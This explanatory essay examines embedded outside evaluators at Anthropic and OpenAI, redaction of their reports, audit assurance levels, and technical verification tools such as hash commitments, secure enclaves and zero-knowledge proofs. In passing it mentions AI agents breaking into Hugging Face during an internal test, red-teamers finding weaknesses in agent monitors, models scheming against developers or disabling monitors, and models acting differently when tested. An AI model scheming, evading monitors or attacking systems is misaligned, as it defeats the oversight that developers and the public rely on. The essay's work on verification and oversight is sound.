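Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Outsiders would find such a slowdown hard to confirm, because a company could keep training models in secret. Amodei therefore proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the company's training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed.

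Altman made a matching promise on 12 September, the weekend the essay appeared. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Details of the attack on Hugging Face had recently alarmed people in the field, so OpenAI had particular reason to want outside approval.

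Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That pledge is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access, which implies that the evaluator can look around inside the company. A developer could satisfy the pledge by hiring a firm to audit a single report.

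### Who went in, and when

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture under their September agreement, though it says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it may also want to help its other clients use Claude, and would then need Anthropic's goodwill apart from the fee. Anthropic also chose Accenture itself, and in Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the factories they audited stopped choosing and paying them.

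On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR takes no payment from Anthropic. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes their access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. In the same announcement, Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

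Accounts of how long METR was inside Anthropic can seem to conflict because they describe different visits. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff looked for holes in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. A longer assessment, of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was therefore already working inside Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay, and only the last two weeks of the assessment came after the October announcement. The figure of six is the number of people and two and a half is their combined working time, so both can be right. Over eleven weeks, that working time adds up to about half a year of work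 for one person.

OpenAI took longer. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including a principle that gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible if an assessor finds a security hole that attackers could use. For other findings, it lets a company announce the repair on the same day the public learns of the fault.

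OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is to send six people for four months. Its question is whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or the models that succeed them, under control.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities.
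- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire is to send researchers who study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

These four tasks are not equally useful to outsiders. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work, which says the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much reason to trust the company.

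METR's part continues an earlier project. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified the patches, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI and METR have agreed in outline on a second assessment of the monitors, which could check the patches.

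### The terms compared

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's disclosures contain the fullest published terms for the OpenAI programme. The terms vary between engagements, as METR's contracts have over the past year, so the table names the organisation where a term is known to apply to only one.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
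| Scope | Risk assessments, including how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first long assessment; Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Tools | Company equipment and internal tools, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, records and tests; Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
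| Contact with staff | About fifteen interviews for the assessment | Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Anthropic promises "employee-like" access | No assessor can read OpenAI's Slack, according to a critic of the programme |
| Payment | None in cash, but free use of Anthropic's models; Anthropic pays Accenture | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
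| Veto | None over METR's conclusions | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Meta-transparency | METR may say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo and Transluce may explain how limits on access and redactions affected their conclusions |

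Under both programmes, the developer can't simply suppress a report, but it can have evidence removed from it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic has no veto, and its full headline said that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators, though Anthropic can still have much of the argument for their verdict removed.

The programmes differ much more in what the evaluator can see. An employee can usually follow a problem from one document to the next and ask nearby colleagues about it. An assessor at OpenAI has to know what to ask for, get permission and then wait, much like the academics who worked with Meta and did not know which data existed. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which protects readers better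 than a vague assurance of deep access.

The restriction on internal-only models seems the most serious of Transluce's terms. Its staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but the public report can cover only released ones. If the unreleased model deceived its users more often than released models do, the public would not learn this from the report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it, because Transluce will send the committee its complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to the committee. This is useful because the committee has some authority over the company, but outsiders would have to trust it to act.

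OpenAI also screens the staff Transluce sends, and may consider security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all of which are proper concerns. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had used such a screen to keep out an awkward critic, unless the evaluator were free to report the rejection.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI admitted credible assessors without being forced to, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of 12 September. He observes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which was stronger. Even if the programme does fulfil the accord, on Hawley's account of trust, people who relied on Altman's promise would still have reason to feel let down.

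### What assessors may repeat

The chance to interview employees is among the best reasons for evaluators to work inside a company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She added that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

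OpenAI also restricts what assessors can publish from conversations with its employees. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that someone switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records, if those records are within its scope, and publish what it finds. It can also ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's remark as a finding.

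There is a case for such a rule. Engineers misremember things, repeat rumours and talk about projects they have only heard of, and an assessor who printed every remark would publish many errors. Employees might also speak more freely if they knew that a careless sentence would not appear in a report with the company's name on it.

The rule works less well when the company would rather not confirm a true remark. Apollo has the right to report a refusal, which alerts readers to the silence, but how much they learn depends on how precisely Apollo can describe what the company refused to confirm. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to attest whether the monitor ran throughout August" than from "OpenAI declined two attestations."

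If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thought their manager had hidden a bad result would have to reveal to the company that they were talking to the assessors, and many people in that position would keep quiet. The rule may therefore discourage the employees most likely to know about misconduct from reporting it.

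### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The first substantial product of either programme is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could progress faster than its safeguards, or than any regulator expects.

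METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They were far from certain, and Bot Mutiny reports that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

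The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
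| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic's models improved about as much in the last year as they would have in almost two years at the old pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index is also getting harder to use because Anthropic's models already do very well on more and more of its benchmarks.

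METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20 per cent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

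News reports could not include all these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how scores on those tasks relate to wider abilities.

### What readers can infer without the evidence

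Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said its competitors could use the confidential material to move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

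Redaction of this kind affects some conclusions more than others. METR published the estimates from the benchmark index and their margins of error, so readers can see that "around twice" is a fair summary of them and that 1.3 is hard to rule out. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is harder to assess, because the removed measures and estimates would presumably help to separate AI's contribution from that of better ideas or more staff. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain.

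A reader can't be more confident about the redacted part than they are in METR. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI caused most of the speed-up. If METR gets questions like this right nine times in ten, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise the reader's confidence to 90 per cent. If METR is right seven times in ten, the ratio is about 2.3 and the verdict should raise it only to 70 per cent. If the evidence were public, rival experts could argue over it, and readers would depend less on their estimate of METR's reliability.

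The redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's honesty, because both careful and careless companies would want to keep research methods from competitors. A company that takes the risks of a race seriously has an additional reason to do so. METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so readers at least know the general nature of what is missing.

Another omission deserves more suspicion. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could have foreseen an unfavourable verdict from its own figures, though it can't have been reacting to one from METR. There may be a harmless explanation, such as the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety. The public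 knows about the cancelled check only because METR was allowed to mention it.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. As in its May report on four developers, METR acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

#### The August report and the threshold

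METR's access was most useful where it could compare what Anthropic published with what Anthropic knew. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

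This is selective disclosure within a single sentence. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have led readers to think Anthropic was clearly below the line when Anthropic privately thought it might be above. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this by reading the public report more carefully, and a system card or a guided tour would not have revealed it either.

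The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

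On 10 November, five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic therefore did not concede METR's point that its models may already have met the threshold in July.

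The filing is stronger evidence than the same words in a blog post, since investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. The dates suggest that METR's review may have hastened the admission, but lawyers preparing a public share offering would have had their own reasons to be exact. Readers still could not see the redacted evidence, and learned only that two parties who had seen it now agreed about the threshold, though for partly different reasons.

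METR's headline estimate, that progress had doubled, is a weaker test of its independence than it may appear, because it supported a case that Anthropic's chief executive was already making. Amodei had written in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and he was using this to argue for slowing down. METR also published a finding that did not support his case, which was that Anthropic's August report had given readers the wrong impression.

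### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The OpenAI programme ran into trouble within three weeks. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its questions. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said OpenAI was acting as though the pilot covered only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already complained that the terms fell short of what it considers a credible embedded evaluation.

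OpenAI says the pilot would give Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with staff help and computing resources. This does not contradict Meinke, because all of those things could concern one part of one model's training. The announcement had sounded broader. For the first stage, it promised "selected public and unreleased models" and training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. But the word "selected", which Apollo had agreed to, gives OpenAI wide discretion.

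The difference is large in view of what Apollo set out to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.
3. Models never attempted subversion during the company's own use of them.
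4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone would detect it.

The first and third claims are about everything the company does. Suppose a developer's training has ten parts, and one of them accidentally rewards a model for disabling its monitors. An assessor who examines one part at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the faulty one. If a reader was 50 per cent confident that the training was sound, a clean result should raise that confidence to only about 53 per cent. If the developer chooses the part and has any idea where the fault is, a clean result should not raise the reader's confidence at all. A fault found in that one part would still be serious evidence that the training was unsound.

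The right to explain the conditions and limits of the work was an essential part of the agreement in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Without it, Apollo might have spent four months on a narrow task and then published a favourable report that most people read as a verdict on OpenAI. Instead, readers learned of the disagreement while the terms could still be changed. Von Arx's colleagues at Nightingale also warned that the limits could prevent a definitive result. None of this shows whether OpenAI narrowed the assignment because it feared what Apollo might find or because staff interpreted a loosely written agreement cautiously.

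### Bank supervisors and invited guests

The argument for embedding evaluators does not depend on how well these first attempts have gone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a model with harmful goals could already have interfered with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and on how its staff respond to warnings, which no test of the model will show. Tests are also less reliable when a model knows it is being tested. Apollo says that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

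Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in persuading people that the work is necessary. Its argument about timing still holds, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI. The argument also supports a demanding version of embedding. A day after that essay, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

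In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges wrote the essay a few days after Amodei's pledge and objects particularly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Unlike supervisors, who work for the government, have legal powers over the bank and do not need its permission to stay, METR works for itself, has no authority over Anthropic and could lose its access if it became a nuisance.

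**Independence.** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The financial links are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, in the form of tokens that would be expensive to buy. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND got the money from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone understood where the money would end up but admits having no proof.

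METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the $10 million is part of that sum, it is about a seventh, a notable share but not enough to make METR dependent on one donor. The social ties seem more worrying, because people often judge their friends' work kindly without meaning to, and having more donors doesn't prevent that. Still, Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's suggestion a "malicious lie". METR criticized the August report seven weeks after the essay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its staff were only there to keep their friends company.

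METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges argues that METR could not even record what the company is doing, let alone check it. This argument would be decisive if METR had to watch everything, but an inspector who can choose records at random does not need to check many more of them at a larger company. METR's small staff is a bigger problem for work that can't be done by sampling, such as understanding how a new training method works or following up fifteen interviews while writing a report.

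METR has the weakest answer to the objection that developers can revoke an evaluator's access, and Gyges ranks this objection last, perhaps mistakenly. A friendship may or may not bias an evaluator, but every evaluator inside these companies knows that the developer can end the visit. The cancelled check on computing power and the dispute over Apollo's scope both happened under agreements the developers had entered voluntarily, and in each case the evaluator could complain publicly but couldn't overrule the developer.

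Bank supervisors are worse placed than METR to inform the public. Their findings usually stay confidential between the bank and the regulator, so depositors learn about a problem only if the regulator acts or the bank fails. This confidentiality is tolerable because the regulator has the power to act on the findings. METR can tell the public what it concluded and what Anthropic removed, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything. That lack of power would matter less if customers, investors or legislators reliably acted on what METR published.

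Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He argues that even a sincere chief executive in that position is a poor choice to write the rules. His objection also applies to the choice of evaluators, since Anthropic selected METR and Accenture, and OpenAI selected its own four evaluators.

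In November, Amodei moved some way towards his critics by proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access as one of these principles. A law could stop a developer from ending the evaluators' visit when it became uncomfortable. It would not by itself settle who picks the evaluators, whether they may interview an employee without telling the company, or who decides that a page is too sensitive to publish.

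## Claims that outsiders can check: audits and technical proofs

Even an evaluator with a legal right to stay inside a company would have to take the company's word for many things, such as whether the model under test is the one customers use. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argues that developers should make claims that outsiders can check. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. "We take safety seriously" is not verifiable in this sense, because almost nothing would clearly contradict it. A developer could instead say, "We gave an outside team 20 working days to attack this version, and published every attack that worked," which a member of that team could contradict.

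They compare AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions behind an aircraft and not on the manufacturer's publicity. They recommend three kinds of mechanism for AI (the example claims in the table are illustrations):

| Kind | Mechanisms | A claim they could support |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits, staged attacks by "red teams", rewards for finding faults, shared reports of incidents | "We fixed the faults that outsiders reported" |
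| Software | Records of how a system was built and used, study of its inner workings, methods that protect private data | "This version of the system made that decision" |
| Hardware | Secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, computing power for academics | "We used this much computing power on this project" |

The technical mechanisms depend on the institutional ones, since a tamper-proof log does little good if nobody independent reads it. The 2020 paper also warns that some important claims can't be verified. One example might be a promise to delay a release even if a rival is about to overtake the company.

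### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes what outside audits of the most advanced AI developers should involve. Auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation against standards matters because a company could make only very modest claims and meet them all. For example, a company that promised only to "consider" test results before a release could go ahead despite a terrible result and still keep its word.

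The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. The company may use a riskier model internally, or it may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined, and a well-guarded public service is little evidence that the company guards its weights well.

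To show how much a given audit can establish, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, its raw reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
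| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's internals, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; a full view of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
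| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; chips sabotaged before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

The AALs describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas the access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what evaluators receive. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they would probably write the same clean report whether or not the company were hiding models. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence but still assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. At AAL-4, they no longer make that assumption, and the paper suggests this level for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

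Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, given enough investment. METR's later eleven-week assessment at Anthropic had roughly the length, internal access and interviews that AAL-2 calls for, but it covered one subject, while a full AAL-2 audit would look at the company's safety practices more broadly. Auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare release decisions with its written rules, and confirm that the model they examined was the one in use.

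AAL-3 would require a bigger change, because auditors could examine any area of concern. Under AAL-3, Anthropic could not have dropped METR's check on its computing power midway, and OpenAI could not have limited Apollo to approved employees. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but both dates were uncertain. The paper described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, partly because the necessary technical tools were immature.

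### Fixing the model before the test

The simplest of these tools is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a file's contents before anyone knows the result of a test. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of letters and digits. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

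A developer can publish the hash of a model before a test. Later, anyone with access to the file can recalculate the hash, and if it matches, the model hasn't changed. An evaluator can publish the hash of a set of questions in the same way and reveal the questions afterwards. This prevents the developer from training the model on the questions before the test and the evaluator from replacing them after seeing the answers.

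A company could also commit to what result would count as a failure, which would have answered Mowshowitz's question about the biological risk threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2. If the threshold were sensitive, Anthropic could have published a hash of it and let a trusted evaluator see the number later. Anthropic would have needed to add a long random string to the number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could have discovered the threshold by hashing every likely number until one matched.

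A developer could commit to 27 versions of a model and reveal only the best, because a commitment to one file does not rule out commitments to others. A public register would let readers count the commitments that the developer never opened. The commitment also needs to cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools, since the developer can use any of these to alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

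### Secure hardware

Someone still has to compare the committed model with the one under test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer. They use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a shielded part of a computer that even its owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The audit works as follows:

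1. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a hash of the software inside with a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor check that this is the software they agreed to use.
2. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted.
3. The software runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. This attestation goes into a public log.
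5. When customers later use the model through an enclave, they receive a signed statement with each answer that it came from the model with that result.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on Amazon's servers, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. Using general-purpose processors instead of a graphics chip multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the enclave roughly doubled that. The researchers expect that graphics chips with secure areas could reduce the cost to about five times the normal level.

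The model also had to be compressed to fit into the enclave. The compressed copy answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, so an attested score for the copy is only rough evidence about the full model.

Everyone must trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the model, since a single broken enclave could leak it. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a similar arrangement on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

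### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For AI, the statement might be "the committed model produced this reply", and the checker would learn nothing about the model's weights.

This is practical only because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a company says that it has multiplied two tables, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and got the result C. Language models spend most of their computing time on multiplications like this. The usual method takes about a trillion individual multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 10,000 numbers, r, and test whether

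A × (B × r) = C × r

That takes about 300 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail if r comes from a large enough range. The company must commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could make up a C that passes. Zero-knowledge systems apply related ideas to a whole computation and use commitments so the checker never has to see the tables.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this for language models. Its authors point out that users can't currently tell whether a reply came from the promised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the results of tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters:

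- Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- A single Nvidia H100 chip produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens is nearly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as producing it, or about 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

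*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At its speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds for that many tokens.

Proving every reply would still be far too expensive for a busy service, but proving one in 1,000 would add less than 10 per cent to the computing bill. An outsider would have to pick those replies after the company had sent them. Otherwise, the company could use the right model only for the replies it knew it would have to prove.

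Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove the system's main security guarantees. It does not promise that the research paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to check that by hand.

### What the proofs leave out

| Tool | What it proves | What it relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The file is the same one the company or evaluator fixed earlier | A sound hash function and someone who can check the file | Whether other versions exist, and whether customers get this one |
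| Attestation | This software ran this test on this model and got this result | The hardware maker and the agreed software | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this reply to this input | Sound mathematics and correct checking software | Whether the committed model is the one the company advertises, and how the company trained it |

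None of these tools proves that the developer chose the right test. A developer could publish a valid attestation for a set of well-known attack prompts, and outsiders would learn little more from the certified result than from the rehearsed refusal in the demonstration room.

These checks also do not prove that the company has hidden nothing else. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) discusses proposals to enforce a worldwide pause in training by checking that computers only run approved models. Such proposals need separate measures to account for undeclared computation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves an AI computing cluster. Passive splitters on the cluster's optical fibres would make the recordings, so the two sides would not have to agree on a processor they both trusted. This might reveal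 undeclared work in a known cluster, but not a cluster that the inspectors don't know about.

To address this problem, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining technical measures, such as accounting for all of a company's computing power, with rewards for whistleblowers. An employee who knows about an undisclosed second cluster could reveal it without any cryptography.

### Inspections at sites with secrets

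Weapons inspectors have faced the conflict between openness and secrecy for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member state request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The host can't refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under what the treaty calls managed access.

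Hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. They may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms in a sensitive building. The inspectors choose which ones, so the host can't pick only places where it has nothing to hide.

A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation the host provided, so governments learn about any obstruction as well as the findings.

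These rules are a better model for AI than a guided tour, but by 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, so they hadn't been tested in a real confrontation. Some of the protections would also need to change, because the treaty lets hosts log off their computers, which at an AI company would hide nearly everything. A chemical plant is hard to move and may leave residues, but a company could copy or delete a model in minutes, so inspectors would need commitments and logs made before they arrived.

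### Rebuilding the demonstration

A company could combine these methods in a demonstration for the legislator's aide:

1. Before the visit, the company publishes commitments to the model, its standing instructions and its filters, and names the product that uses them. It also commits to a numbered list of the other versions in use inside the company.
2. The aide brings prompts that the company has not seen. An independent specialist has helped to write them, and has included unusual phrasings and long conversations meant to wear down the model's resistance. The aide rolls dice to choose an internal version for a second round.
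3. Both sides agree in advance how many times to run each prompt. The system logs every run, including crashes and restarts. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can delete an entry without breaking the chain. The aide takes the final hash home.
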